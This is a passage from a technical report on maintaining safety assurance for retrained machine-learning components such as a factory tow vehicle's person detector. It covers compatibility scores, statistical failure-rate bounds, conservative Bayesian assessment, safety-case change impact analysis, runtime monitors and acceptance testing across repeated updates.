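Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score as the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. In the worked example it is 9,300/9,500, or 97.9%. They then trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and credit default, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. Every new version performed better overall, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. This increase in training data is larger than in most updates to a mature product, which may partly explain the low scores.

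An extra penalty for new errors improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. The simplest form of that penalty is the "extra weight" method in the table above, which barely helped Yan and colleagues on ImageNet and increased negative flips on their second image collection. Success with small classifiers evidently doesn't guarantee success with image networks. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user's experience, and the gains varied widely between users. However, giving each user a separate version would bring back the problem of a fleet whose members all differ.

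### What failure-free hours can show

Tests cover situations that someone thought to include, and operation adds evidence from situations that nobody planned. If the record contains no failures, engineers can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Assume that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). The rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance satisfies

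e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

A failure rate above 3/T would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability, so 3/T is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

If version 1 of the detector has run for a million hours without a dangerous failure, the bound is 3 in a million per hour. Version 2 has run for 10,000 hours, also without a dangerous failure. If its developers discard the earlier evidence, they can claim only 3 in 10,000 per hour, a bound 100 times weaker, even though version 2 may be just as safe.

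Frequent updates make this worse. A fleet of 200 vehicles working 16 hours a day needs about ten months to collect a million hours. If the manufacturer releases a new version every ten weeks, each version collects only 224,000 hours before the next one replaces it. A version's own record therefore cannot support a bound below about 13 in a million per hour, however safe that version is.

The calculation also requires that the hours resemble future use and that someone notices every failure. Even under good conditions, the method is hard to use for very demanding targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

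### Reasons to carry evidence over

Discarding every earlier hour is too harsh when most of the vehicle is unchanged. The old record still says a lot about the brakes and the camera, provided that the new detector doesn't make the vehicle use them differently. For the detector itself, a comparison of the two versions can connect the old evidence to the new model. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong too or the case is a negative flip. So

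P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(negative flip)

Suppose the developers replay 100,000 hours of representative recordings through both versions and find no dangerous negative flips. By the 3/T rule, the rate of such flips is at most 30 per million hours. Adding the old version's bound of 3 per million hours gives a bound of 33 per million hours for version 2. This combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. It is still about nine times tighter than the bound from version 2's own 10,000 hours.

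When both versions run on the same recordings, people only need to check the moments where the outputs differ, since the new version can't have introduced an error where they match. But recordings can't show how workers would have reacted to the new version's braking. They also have to be continuous, since clips of emergency stops alone would leave out missed detections. Repeating the comparison at every release increases the chance of wrongly passing at least one bad version, so acceptance tests have to allow for this.

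### A replacement that is thought to be better

Regulators already accept some arguments for a new system's safety that rest on comparison with the old one. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what it replaces. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced...*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what an assessor can conclude from believing, without being certain, that the new system is at least as safe as the old one.

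They use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails when something calls on it to act. An example is an emergency system that fails to shut down a reactor. The old and new systems must have the same function and the same environment, and the new system's tests must be independent and representative of real use. The assessor then states two beliefs:

P(p_old ≤ p_A) = 1 − α

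P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

The assessor starts with two beliefs. The first is confidence that the old system's failure probability, p_old, is no higher than some value p_A, with α as the remaining doubt. The second is confidence that the new system's failure probability, p_new, is no higher than p_old. A standard Bayesian analysis would also need a probability for every possible combination of p_old and p_new, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference instead considers every distribution that fits the two beliefs and reports the worst result.

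Before anyone tests the new system, both beliefs are true together with a probability of at least c − α. In that case, the new system fails on at most a fraction p_A of demands. In all other cases, the worst possibility is that it always fails. When c is greater than α, the worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

With p_A = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the worst-case estimate is about 0.011 if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is only 90% confident of this (c = 0.9), the estimate rises to about 0.111, roughly ten times as high.

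Tests soon rule out the highest failure probabilities, because a system that often fails is unlikely to pass many tests in a row. With c = 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.00104 after 1,000 failure-free tests, but it can never fall below 0.001 because both systems might have a failure probability of exactly p_A. Some confidence that the old system is free of faults would remove this lower limit, but that belief is hard to defend for a detector with known errors.

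A fuller description of the old system also helps. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure probability, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. The table shows the new system's worst-case expected number of failures per million demands.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
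|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 538 |
| 10,000 | 261 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 39 |
| Limit with endless testing | 105 | 10 |

Doubt has little effect on the estimate at first, but a large effect after many tests. After 100,000 tests, the estimate of the assessor with 10% doubt is more than three times as high as that of the assessor with 1% doubt, and further testing can hardly improve it.

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one will still be too optimistic if they start with the old system's distribution and update it with the new test results. If the old system is poor, the new one could be mediocre, and a mediocre system is more likely than a poor one to pass the tests. In another of the paper's examples, which assumes complete certainty that the new system is no worse, the conservative estimate after 100,000 tests is 26 failures per million demands,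 but this method gives about 9.

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had assigned a value to c in practice. For bug fixes, they suggest that 0.5 could be a cautious value, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. That reasoning is weaker for retraining, which changes the model's behaviour everywhere. A developer could instead estimate c by counting how often its earlier retrained versions were no worse than the ones they replaced, if it had measured each version well enough to tell.

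Later papers relax some of the restrictions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to other claims of improvement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes the need for independent tests, which matters for a vehicle that passes the same racks all day. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

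The analysis so far covers a new system in the old environment. The same mathematics applies to an old system in a new environment, but the belief in doubt is then that the new conditions are no harder. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V in the mistaken belief that the new rocket was no more demanding. If an update also extends the tow vehicle's routes, the safety argument depends on believing both that the new model is no worse than the old one and that the new routes are no harder.

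### Should miles driven by earlier versions count?

Developers of driverless cars face the same question when they add up the miles driven by successive versions of their software. One reason to count them all is that serious crashes are rare. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. Showing with 95% confidence that a single version's fatality rate is no higher would take 3/(1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need almost a year to cover that distance, and the developer would probably replace the software several times before then. Successive versions also share sensors, vehicles, much of their training data and a development process, so judging each version only on its own miles discards relevant evidence.

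Very small samples can mislead too. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post about data on Tesla's driving software, attributes one early release's apparent peak in performance to a handful of drives. The figure fell as more drives came in, and a change in the software isn't needed to explain the fall. The post is weak evidence about Tesla's safety, but it illustrates the risk of dividing data too finely.

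The argument against pooling is that a pooled rate describes a mixture of versions, while passengers ride with only the newest. If earlier versions had 90 serious crashes in 90 million miles and the newest had 20 in 10 million, the newest version's crash rate would be twice as high as theirs, but the pooled rate would rise only from 1 to 1.1 per million miles. Roth also found what appeared to be a real decline in one later release, which pooling could have hidden in the same way.

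Pooling is especially misleading if the developer keeps the old miles but removes the crashes whose causes it believes it has fixed. The remaining record then looks better than that of any version that drove. Old miles driven on easier roads or in better weather cause a similar problem if the operational design domain has since grown.

A compromise is to count each old mile or hour as a fraction w of a new one. For the tow vehicle, the bound becomes

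3/(10,000 + w × 1,000,000)

The result is 300 in a million per hour with w = 0, about 27 with w = 0.1, and about 3 with w = 1. It depends almost entirely on w, which the developer can't determine from the old hours. The developer has to justify the value with evidence that links the versions, such as the replay comparison above or a direct comparison with earlier driving releases. Without such evidence, the old hours are useful for judging the unchanged parts of the vehicle and deciding what to test, but the safety claim for the new model should rest on its own record.

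## What steps would an update-and-assurance cycle contain?

Developers who can carry over only part of their old evidence need a procedure for deciding what to check again. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York proposed one in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They write that under current practice a retrained model needs a full assessment and a new safety case, so the developer has to repeat the whole of AMLAS. They want the work to match the size of the change. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers. Transfer assurance would likewise keep parts of the safety case and re-examine the rest.

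Picardi and colleagues illustrate the proposal with short examples but did no experiments. They didn't run the process on a real system or measure how much work it saves. The proposal covers only offline retraining.

### The York cycle

1. Developers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS.
2. They go through the assumptions, context and evidence in the safety case and build monitors for the conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. A written justification records why each monitor exists.
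3. The system operates until a response trigger arrives. This is an observation or decision that starts an assessment of whether the model or its safety case must change. A monitor can raise one, and so can a developer who wants to improve the model.
4. Engineers assess how the change affects the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report.
5. If the model needs retraining, they choose a retraining strategy and an assurance strategy together, so that the way they retrain limits what they have to assure again.
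6. They retrain the model, repeat the affected AMLAS activities and update the safety case.
7. They revise the monitors to fit the new safety case, deploy them with the new model and wait for the next trigger.

The first two steps happen once, and the others repeat throughout the system's life. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) already allows a finding at any stage to send developers back to an earlier one, for example from verification to data collection. Transfer assurance adds another loop that starts from operation.

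### Deriving monitors from the safety case

One of the York examples is an object classifier. Its safety case treats risk as a combination of the harm from a wrong classification and how often the system encounters the object. Verification gives an accuracy of 0.87, and assumptions about the operating domain give one encounter per 10 hours.

A short calculation shows why the second number needs a monitor. If the accuracy is the share of encounters that the classifier gets right, errors occur at a rate of

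0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 per hour

or about once every 77 hours. If encounters become twice as frequent, errors occur about once every 38 hours, although the model and its accuracy are the same as before. Repeating the old verification tests would not reveal the problem.

Picardi and colleagues suggest counting how often the classifier predicts the class in question and raising a trigger if the frequency shifts. In 1,000 hours with 100 encounters, the classifier would correctly predict that class about 87 times. Random variation would typically move this count by about 9, so if encounters doubled, the new count of 174 would stand out.

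This monitor can miss a rise in errors because it counts the model's own outputs. Suppose encounters double, but the new objects look unfamiliar, so accuracy falls to 0.435. The classifier would still make 87 correct predictions in 1,000 hours, while its errors would rise from 13 to 113. Counting encounters with a separate sensor would avoid this problem.

The second example is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case records this as part of its context, so the system needs a monitor that detects voices that don't sound adult. The recogniser may work well on children's speech, but the safety case contains no evidence that it does.

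*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) offers a more systematic way to find such conditions. For each claim in the safety argument, engineers identify what could challenge it in operation, then work out what counter-evidence a monitor could collect. For the tow vehicle, one claim is that the detector finds people across the factory's range of lighting. An aisle darker than any test image would challenge that claim, and a light meter could detect it. Sensors can't check some assumptions. For example, no instrument on the vehicle can measure whether the original hazard analysis found the right requirements, so engineers have to review that assumption when they investigate incidents.

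### Monitoring without correct answers

Besides the shortage of correct answers during operation, Picardi and colleagues point out that distribution shift is hard to detect in complex inputs such as images. They suggest several indirect checks:

- **Agreement between sensors.** An agricultural drone has a camera with six channels, each of which can have its own analysis. Suppose that when channels 1, 3 and 4 predict a certain outcome, channel 2 normally agrees with probability 0.98. A lower rate of agreement in operation suggests that the inputs have changed.
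- **Measured conditions.** Developers may know how the accuracy of a road-sign classifier falls as fog thickens. A moisture sensor can then be used to estimate its current accuracy and raise a trigger when conditions leave the safe range.
- **Physical consistency.** A pedestrian cannot vanish or jump to an impossible place between video frames, so a box that does so indicates a fault.
- **Context.** A 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway. If GPS places the car on one, the detection is probably a false positive.
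- **Warning signs.** Frequent emergency stops, or frequent handovers to a human driver, suggest that something needs investigation.

The sensor check can detect small changes if there are enough readings. Over 10,000 independent readings, an agreement rate of 0.98 gives about 200 disagreements, and 300 would be far outside normal variation. But a shift that causes the same error in every channel may leave the agreement rate unchanged.

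The other checks have gaps too. Checking physical consistency can't reveal a person whom the detector misses in every frame. The number of emergency stops could fall as a detector gets worse, because a vehicle doesn't brake for people it fails to detect. Picardi and colleagues point out that many factors can change together in open environments, which makes it hard to identify the combinations that matter.

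A response trigger starts an investigation that may take days or weeks, so the system also needs to react immediately. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, so the rest of the system can respond. Zeller and colleagues require a driverless train to handle new situations itself, for example by switching to a safe state, and to pass the data on to the next round of development.

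### Assessing a trigger

Picardi and colleagues expect the impact assessment to rely on human expertise and judgement rather than software, because the engineers have to understand the safety case and the reason for the monitor. The written justification from step 2 helps them, especially if the people who built the monitor have left.

Industrial standards already include this assessment. Cârlan and co-authors report that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, both divide safety case maintenance into analysing the impact of a change and updating the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this maintenance to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. The survey also found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic,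 so engineers redo work unnecessarily.

An assessment can end without any retraining. Engineers may be able to restrict operation to avoid the situation behind the trigger, and narrow the scope of the safety case to match. For example, the operators of the speech recogniser could limit it to adult users. The existing evidence for the model would still apply within the smaller scope. This works only if the operators can reliably keep the system out of the excluded situation, and it makes the system less useful.

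If a model performs poorly on one subclass of objects, engineers could collect more data, label the subclass separately or restrict the system. Each option has drawbacks, and Picardi and colleagues say that no guidance exists on how to choose.

### Finding the affected evidence

Searching a large safety case by hand is slow, and a change can affect unexpected parts of it. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, designed a tool to help with this search. Their example is a factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking, much like the tow vehicle. Moving it to a factory with narrower corridors or a different operating speed can invalidate its safety case even if the model stays the same.

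Each assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case is written as a metric or a logical formula where possible, and given descriptive tags. After a change, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and a tool highlights the matching parts of the safety case. Where a formula exists, the tool can evaluate it with the new values.

The braking example concerns false positives. A detector that reports a person who isn't there makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, and the safety case claims that this affects performance but not safety. That claim is true only if nothing hits the vehicle from behind. Cheng and colleagues express the supporting argument as a simplified formula, which in words is:

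If the detector reports an object that doesn't exist, the combined sensors indicate an object close ahead, and the gap to the vehicle behind is at least that vehicle's maximum braking distance, then that gap stays above zero until the front vehicle has had time to stop.

Its tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle behind travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, its braking distance is

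v²/(2a) = 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres

so a gap of 1.5 metres is enough. The factory then raises the speed limit to 2 metres per second, which increases the braking distance to 2 metres. A search for "braking distance" leads the engineer to the claim about false positives, which might otherwise have seemed unrelated to a speed limit. False positives have become a safety problem although nobody has changed the detector.

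The example also shows a pitfall in writing evidence as if-then formulas, which count as true whenever the "if" part is false. With a gap of 1.5 metres and a braking distance of 2 metres, the formula is therefore true, and a tool that evaluated only the whole formula would not raise an alarm. The safety case needs a separate check that vehicles keep the required gap.

Some changes leave the argument intact. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a higher detection frame rate, which only shortens the distance that the vehicle travels before it stops. They describe three levels of repair:

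1. **Every piece of evidence is still valid.** The engineer changes the stored parameter and closes the task. The argument may have gaps, so Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the tests as an extra check.
2. **Some evidence is invalid, but developers can restore it.** They might collect more data and improve the model until it meets the same requirements again. The structure of the argument stays the same.
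3. **The argument no longer fits.** This could happen if developers replaced object detection, which draws boxes, with semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to each pixel. The new model would make different kinds of errors, so people would have to rework the argument.

The team built a research prototype that displays the safety case as a tree, marks invalid evidence in red, and connects to a tool for testing neural networks. They did not measure how many affected items it found or missed. A search finds only correctly tagged items, so a missing tag could hide an invalid assumption.

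*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) focuses on changes to the inputs that a learned component must handle. Its tool analyses how these changes affect data sets and performance requirements, and recommends how engineers should respond. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the tool on pedestrian detection for automated driving. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), which deals with families of related software products, compares several ways of finding affected arguments. With one, people must still inspect the argument and the system to remove false alarms. Another works only with a particular argument template for learned components.

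All these methods trace dependencies, and every test of the detector's behaviour depends on its parameters. An accurate trace after retraining would therefore mark all those test results as affected. The methods can still save work on requirements, data checks and evidence about other parts of the system.

### Repeating only part of AMLAS

Picardi and colleagues hope to reduce assurance work further by controlling how the model changes. If developers add a subclass, they may need only a small set of new images and some new labels for old ones. They would have to justify the new data and labels, but they might not need new assurance activities for the historical data or the frozen parts of the network.

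The second saving is harder to justify. Write the detector as two parts:

h(x) = g_w(f_φ(x))

Here f turns an image into features and g turns the features into an output. Developers freeze f's parameters φ and retrain g's parameters w, which become w′. Evidence about f alone is still valid because f has not changed. But for an old image, the detector now computes g_w′(f_φ(x)) instead of g_w(f_φ(x)), and the two outputs may differ. Developers therefore still have to test the complete detector on old images, even if 95% of its parameters are the same.

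Freezing f does limit how the model can change. If two images produce identical features, every later version with the same f will give both images the same output. This could help someone prove a property of all those versions. It can also prevent a repair, because if f gives a kneeling worker and a crate the same features, retraining g cannot make the model distinguish them.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partially assuring incrementally learned models. Their cycle includes a point where engineers decide what to repeat, but it lacks a method for making that decision for the network itself.

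Reinforcement learning makes the stages even harder to separate. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn from rewards. Developers write the reward function in the model learning stage, but it affects which situations the model explores and therefore the data that an earlier stage is supposed to assure. Developers who change the reward may have to repeat both stages. The paper illustrates its method with a vehicle in a goods delivery system and leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

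### Safe MLOps for driverless trains

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, joins the development of models with their operation so that developers can release new versions often. Zeller and colleagues add safety work to this loop. Their process for driverless trains has three linked lifecycles:

- **System engineering** covers nine stages, from defining the operational design domain to integration, testing and operation.
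- **The data and machine learning lifecycle** covers data preparation, model design, training and verification.
- **Safety engineering** covers hazard analysis, failure analysis, the safety concept, the safety case, its assessment, and monitoring in operation.

Information passes between the lifecycles throughout. For example, the operational design domain is an input to both the hazard analysis and the machine learning work, and model verification results become evidence in the safety case.

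Tests follow a fixed order, and each step adds more of the real train:

1. Developers test the model alone on a set of test data.
2. They combine it with the other software and test both in simulation, which engineers call software-in-the-loop testing.
3. They install the software on the intended hardware with physical sensors, which is hardware-in-the-loop testing.
4. They test the train on real tracks, first in shadow mode, where the new model doesn't control the train, and then in an operative mode, where it does.

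This order lets developers find many faults before a train moves, and the later tests reveal faults that can't appear in the earlier ones. For example, a model that passes in simulation might respond too slowly on the train's own computer.

The safety case must then pass an independent assessment before the train enters operation. York's three stages don't include an independent assessor, but the York proposal covers in more detail what happens when an assumption fails. Zeller and colleagues list as open questions how to adapt a safety case automatically when the operational design domain or the data change, and how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system. A railway operator could use York's impact assessment to decide what work is needed and the Siemens sequence to carry it out, but neither group has tested that combination. Zeller and colleagues planned to build their process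 as an automated pipeline and evaluate it in an industrial use case.

The 2025 paper *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* makes a similar proposal for aircraft. It extends the European aviation regulator's W-shaped process, which adds data management and model training to the traditional V-model. Engineers would re-evaluate the learned component in response to information from operation. The detailed requirements for each subsystem could change, but the high-level requirements would stay fixed so that separately developed subsystems remain compatible. The paper notes that two earlier studies of the W-shaped process, on visual landing guidance and traffic detection, did not cover changes after certification.

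### Updating confidence during operation

A monitor with a threshold gives only a yes-or-no signal, but some researchers want to measure how well a system's operation supports a claim. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) argues that such a measure could be used to trigger an intervention when assurance drops during a mission. The paper covers how to measure assurance and leaves updates during operation to later research.

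Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried such updates on a component that finds traffic cones at roadworks. They attach a safety performance indicator to a claim, meaning a safety metric with a threshold. They also describe confidence in the claim with three numbers that add up to 1, namely belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). With r successes and s failures, these are

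b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

During operation, a video frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half of the nearby cones. Every 10 frames produce a new set of three numbers. If three of the 10 frames are violations, belief is 7/12 (0.58) and disbelief is 3/12 (0.25).

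Adding these 10 results to the original counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955 (2,341/2,452), because the old tests greatly outnumber the new frames. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief whenever violations occur. Confidence then falls at once and recovers gradually over a long period without violations.

The only tests of the method were in CARLA, a driving simulator. Belief in the claim fell after the component missed cones, then slowly recovered. It rose during a drive without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive. These results show that the update rule works as designed, but the experiment didn't test whether a low confidence score predicts accidents.

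The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone. A real car would not have this information and would need indirect checks like those in the York proposal. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a car often sees nearly the same scene for several seconds. Herd and colleagues plan to relax this assumption. They suggest starting data collection or retraining when confidence falls persistently, and requiring a minimum amount of evidence so that a brief dip doesn't cause an overreaction.

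### Arguments designed for change

Engineers can also write the original argument with later updates in mind. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for adaptation and change over time, as well as templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why an argument could be wrong.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes a pattern whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers would support this claim by showing that they followed a change-control procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that safety indicators are within preset limits. An audit trail would record who approved the updated safety case.

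A small test comparing the old and new versions may not find a statistically significant difference even if the new version is much worse, so an acceptance test also needs a limit on how much worse the new version may be. The paper's case study compares one human reviewer plus an AI system with two human reviewers on 200 synthetic tender applications. It doesn't test this pattern because it involves no model update.

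Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a safety case in which engineers review a claim again if a monitor detects a broken assumption or if confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, the engineers classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They decide what to do first based on each claim's importance for safety and the estimated cost of new evidence. They then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

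The team built only the part that works before deployment. Its software reruns mathematical checks and regenerates the corresponding argument whenever an engineer saves a changed specification. The team demonstrated it on the control logic of an illustrative nuclear inspection robot and left learned components to future work. Software can rerun a check on control logic automatically, but renewing the evidence for a pedestrian detector may require thousands of newly labelled images.

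Realistic tests are also scarce outside safety cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies and found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings or over long periods. The mechanisms it reviewed rarely joined monitoring, development records and human responsibility in one working loop.

### A worked update

The following update to the tow vehicles' detector is invented, including the numbers. Ten vehicles run version 4 for 16 hours a day each. Each vehicle also has a laser scanner that stops it when an obstacle is very close, but the scanner can't tell a person from a crate. The safety case assumes that a vehicle meets a kneeling worker once every 50 hours and that the detector misses at most 1% of these workers. That allows one miss per 5,000 hours of a vehicle's operation. When the detector misses a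 worker, the scanner has to stop the vehicle.

**The monitor.** The monitor counts cases where the scanner stops the vehicle, the detector has drawn no box, and the obstacle then moves away by itself. Such an obstacle is usually a person, so the count stands in for missed people, whom the developers can't count directly. The developers expect one case per 500 vehicle hours and set the trigger at five. If cases occur independently, random variation would cause a false alarm about once every two years.

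**The trigger.** One week, the monitor records nine cases in 500 hours. The factory immediately limits all vehicles to walking pace while the engineers investigate.

**The impact assessment.** The engineers watch the nine recordings. Six show workers kneeling at low shelves that the factory has just installed, and three show standing workers near a loading door in low evening sun. From work records, the engineers estimate that vehicles now meet a kneeling worker every 20 hours, or 25 times in the period, so the detector missed the worker in about a quarter of those meetings. Both numbers in the assumption are wrong, and the engineers explain why in the change impact report.

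**A restriction instead of retraining.** The glare affects one door for about 40 minutes a day, so collecting enough images of it would take months. The vehicles can use another route. Rather than change the detector to handle glare, the engineers keep the vehicles away from the door whenever a light sensor detects it, and they remove that situation from the operational design domain. They test the sensor and the route control and add the results to the safety case.

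**A decision to retrain.** Closing every aisle with low shelves would stop most deliveries, so the kneeling workers require a new version. To keep the limit of one miss per 5,000 hours with an encounter every 20 hours, the detector may miss no more than 20/5,000, or 0.4%, of kneeling workers. The team collects 3,000 new images and plans to freeze the early layers of the network and retrain the later ones on old and new images together. It then searches the safety case for affected evidence:

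| Evidence for version 4 | Status | Work for version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Uncertain | Review it for hazards from the low shelves |
| Requirement for kneeling workers | Invalid | Reduce the permitted miss rate from 1% to 0.4% |
| Label checks on old images | Valid | Reuse them |
| Balance of the training data | Uncertain | Calculate it again with the new images |
| Verification results | Invalid | Repeat all tests and add kneeling workers |
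| Speed on the vehicle's computer | Uncertain | Repeat a short test |
| Laser scanner tests | Valid | Reuse them |

**Verification.** By the 3/T rule, applied to test cases instead of hours, 750 independent cases without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 0.4% with 95% confidence. The first candidate finds all 750 kneeling workers but misses 14 workers carrying boxes whom version 4 found. The team rejects it, although it would have passed a test of kneeling workers alone. The developers add more images of people carrying boxes and train a second candidate. Because the developers have seen the first candidate's failures, a separate group collects new verification cases, which the second candidate passes.

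**Assessment and release.** The team tests the new version in simulation, then on the vehicle's hardware, and then in shadow mode. An independent assessor reviews the change impact report, the updated safety case and the test results. She asks whether the laser scanner tests included people kneeling behind low shelves. They did not, so the team was wrong to mark that evidence as valid. The team repeats the scanner tests, they pass, and the assessor approves the release.

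**New monitors.** The developers change the expected encounter rate to one every 20 hours and add a monitor for the light sensor at the loading door. They keep the old trigger of five unexplained scanner stops until version 5 has enough operating hours to justify a different one. The factory then installs version 5 and lifts the walking-pace limit but keeps the restriction at the loading door.

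## How should acceptance tests work when updates keep coming?

The tow vehicles' detector will need more updates after version 5, perhaps many. Before each release, developers apply an acceptance test, a rule for deciding from test results whether the new version may replace the current one. A rule that works well for a single update can still let harmful versions through, or allow the model to slowly get worse, when developers use it repeatedly.

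### Superiority and non-inferiority

Acceptance tests for detectors and diagnostic models usually measure sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, such as images with a person in them, that a model finds. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it classifies as negative. Developers can often raise one by letting the other fall, so they need to check both.

Let d be the new version's true sensitivity minus the old version's. In a superiority test, developers start by assuming that the new version is no better (d ≤ 0) and reject that assumption only when the test results would be very unlikely if it were true. In practice, they calculate a confidence interval for d, and the new version passes if the whole interval lies above zero.

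A non-inferiority test is less strict. The developers choose a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss they will tolerate, and the new version passes if the whole interval lies above −m. Too little data widens the interval, which makes the new version less likely to pass.

Both versions normally run on the same cases. If the new version corrects b of the old version's errors and makes c new ones among n cases, the estimated difference and its approximate 95% interval are

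(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the earlier example with 10,000 test cases, the new detector corrected 300 errors and made 200 new ones. The formula gives an accuracy gain of 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, so the new version passes a superiority test. But it would fail any sensible non-inferiority test on crouching workers, where it lost 80 points. Developers therefore need separate tests for groups of cases that involve serious hazards.

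Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. A margin of ten percentage points allows the new version to miss up to 100 more people than the old one for every 1,000 in the vehicle's path. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) combine non-inferiority and superiority tests in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one.

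### False approvals accumulate

Suppose that each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. If developers propose ten harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If each harmful update has probability η of passing the test, the chance that at least one of G harmful updates passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*). With η = 0.05, that chance is 92% after 50 harmful updates. Good updates don't add to this risk, so a developer who rarely proposes harmful ones faces less of it.

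The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk among the tests. For a total risk of 5% over ten updates, each harmful update may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. In the tow vehicle example, detecting all 750 kneeling workers in the test showed with 95% confidence that the miss rate was at most 0.4%. Showing the same limit with the 99.5% confidence now required would take about 1,320 workers, again without a miss.

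Bonferroni requires developers to know the number of updates in advance. Sun and colleagues instead use a series of shrinking allowances. Leaving out a small reserve in their method, update number r gets

δ_r = 6δ/(π²r²)

where δ is the total permitted risk. These allowances add up to δ however many updates follow, because the sum of 1/r² over all r is π²/6. With δ = 5%, the detector's first update would need about 870 kneeling workers without a miss, the tenth about 2,020 and the hundredth about 3,170. The hundredth test is less than four times as large as the first, although its allowance is 10,000 times smaller.

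Sun and colleagues tried this procedure on AI agents that analyse data to decide, for example, whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product. The agents were supposed to reach a false positive conclusion in at most 5% of cases. As a language model kept updating the agents, their error rates in the two examples reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the procedure but stayed at or below 4.5% with it. Each test used newly simulated data, which costs much less to produce than new pictures of kneeling workers. However, a guarantee from simulated data covers only the scenarios in the simulation.

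Developers also mislead themselves when they try many candidates and submit the one with the best score. Even if no candidate is better than the current model, random variation will make some look better. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens when developers accept any update that improves the validation score. Across five collections of data sets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. The share was 38% to 64% for updates that raised the validation score by half a point or less, and at most 4% for those that raised it by more than two points.

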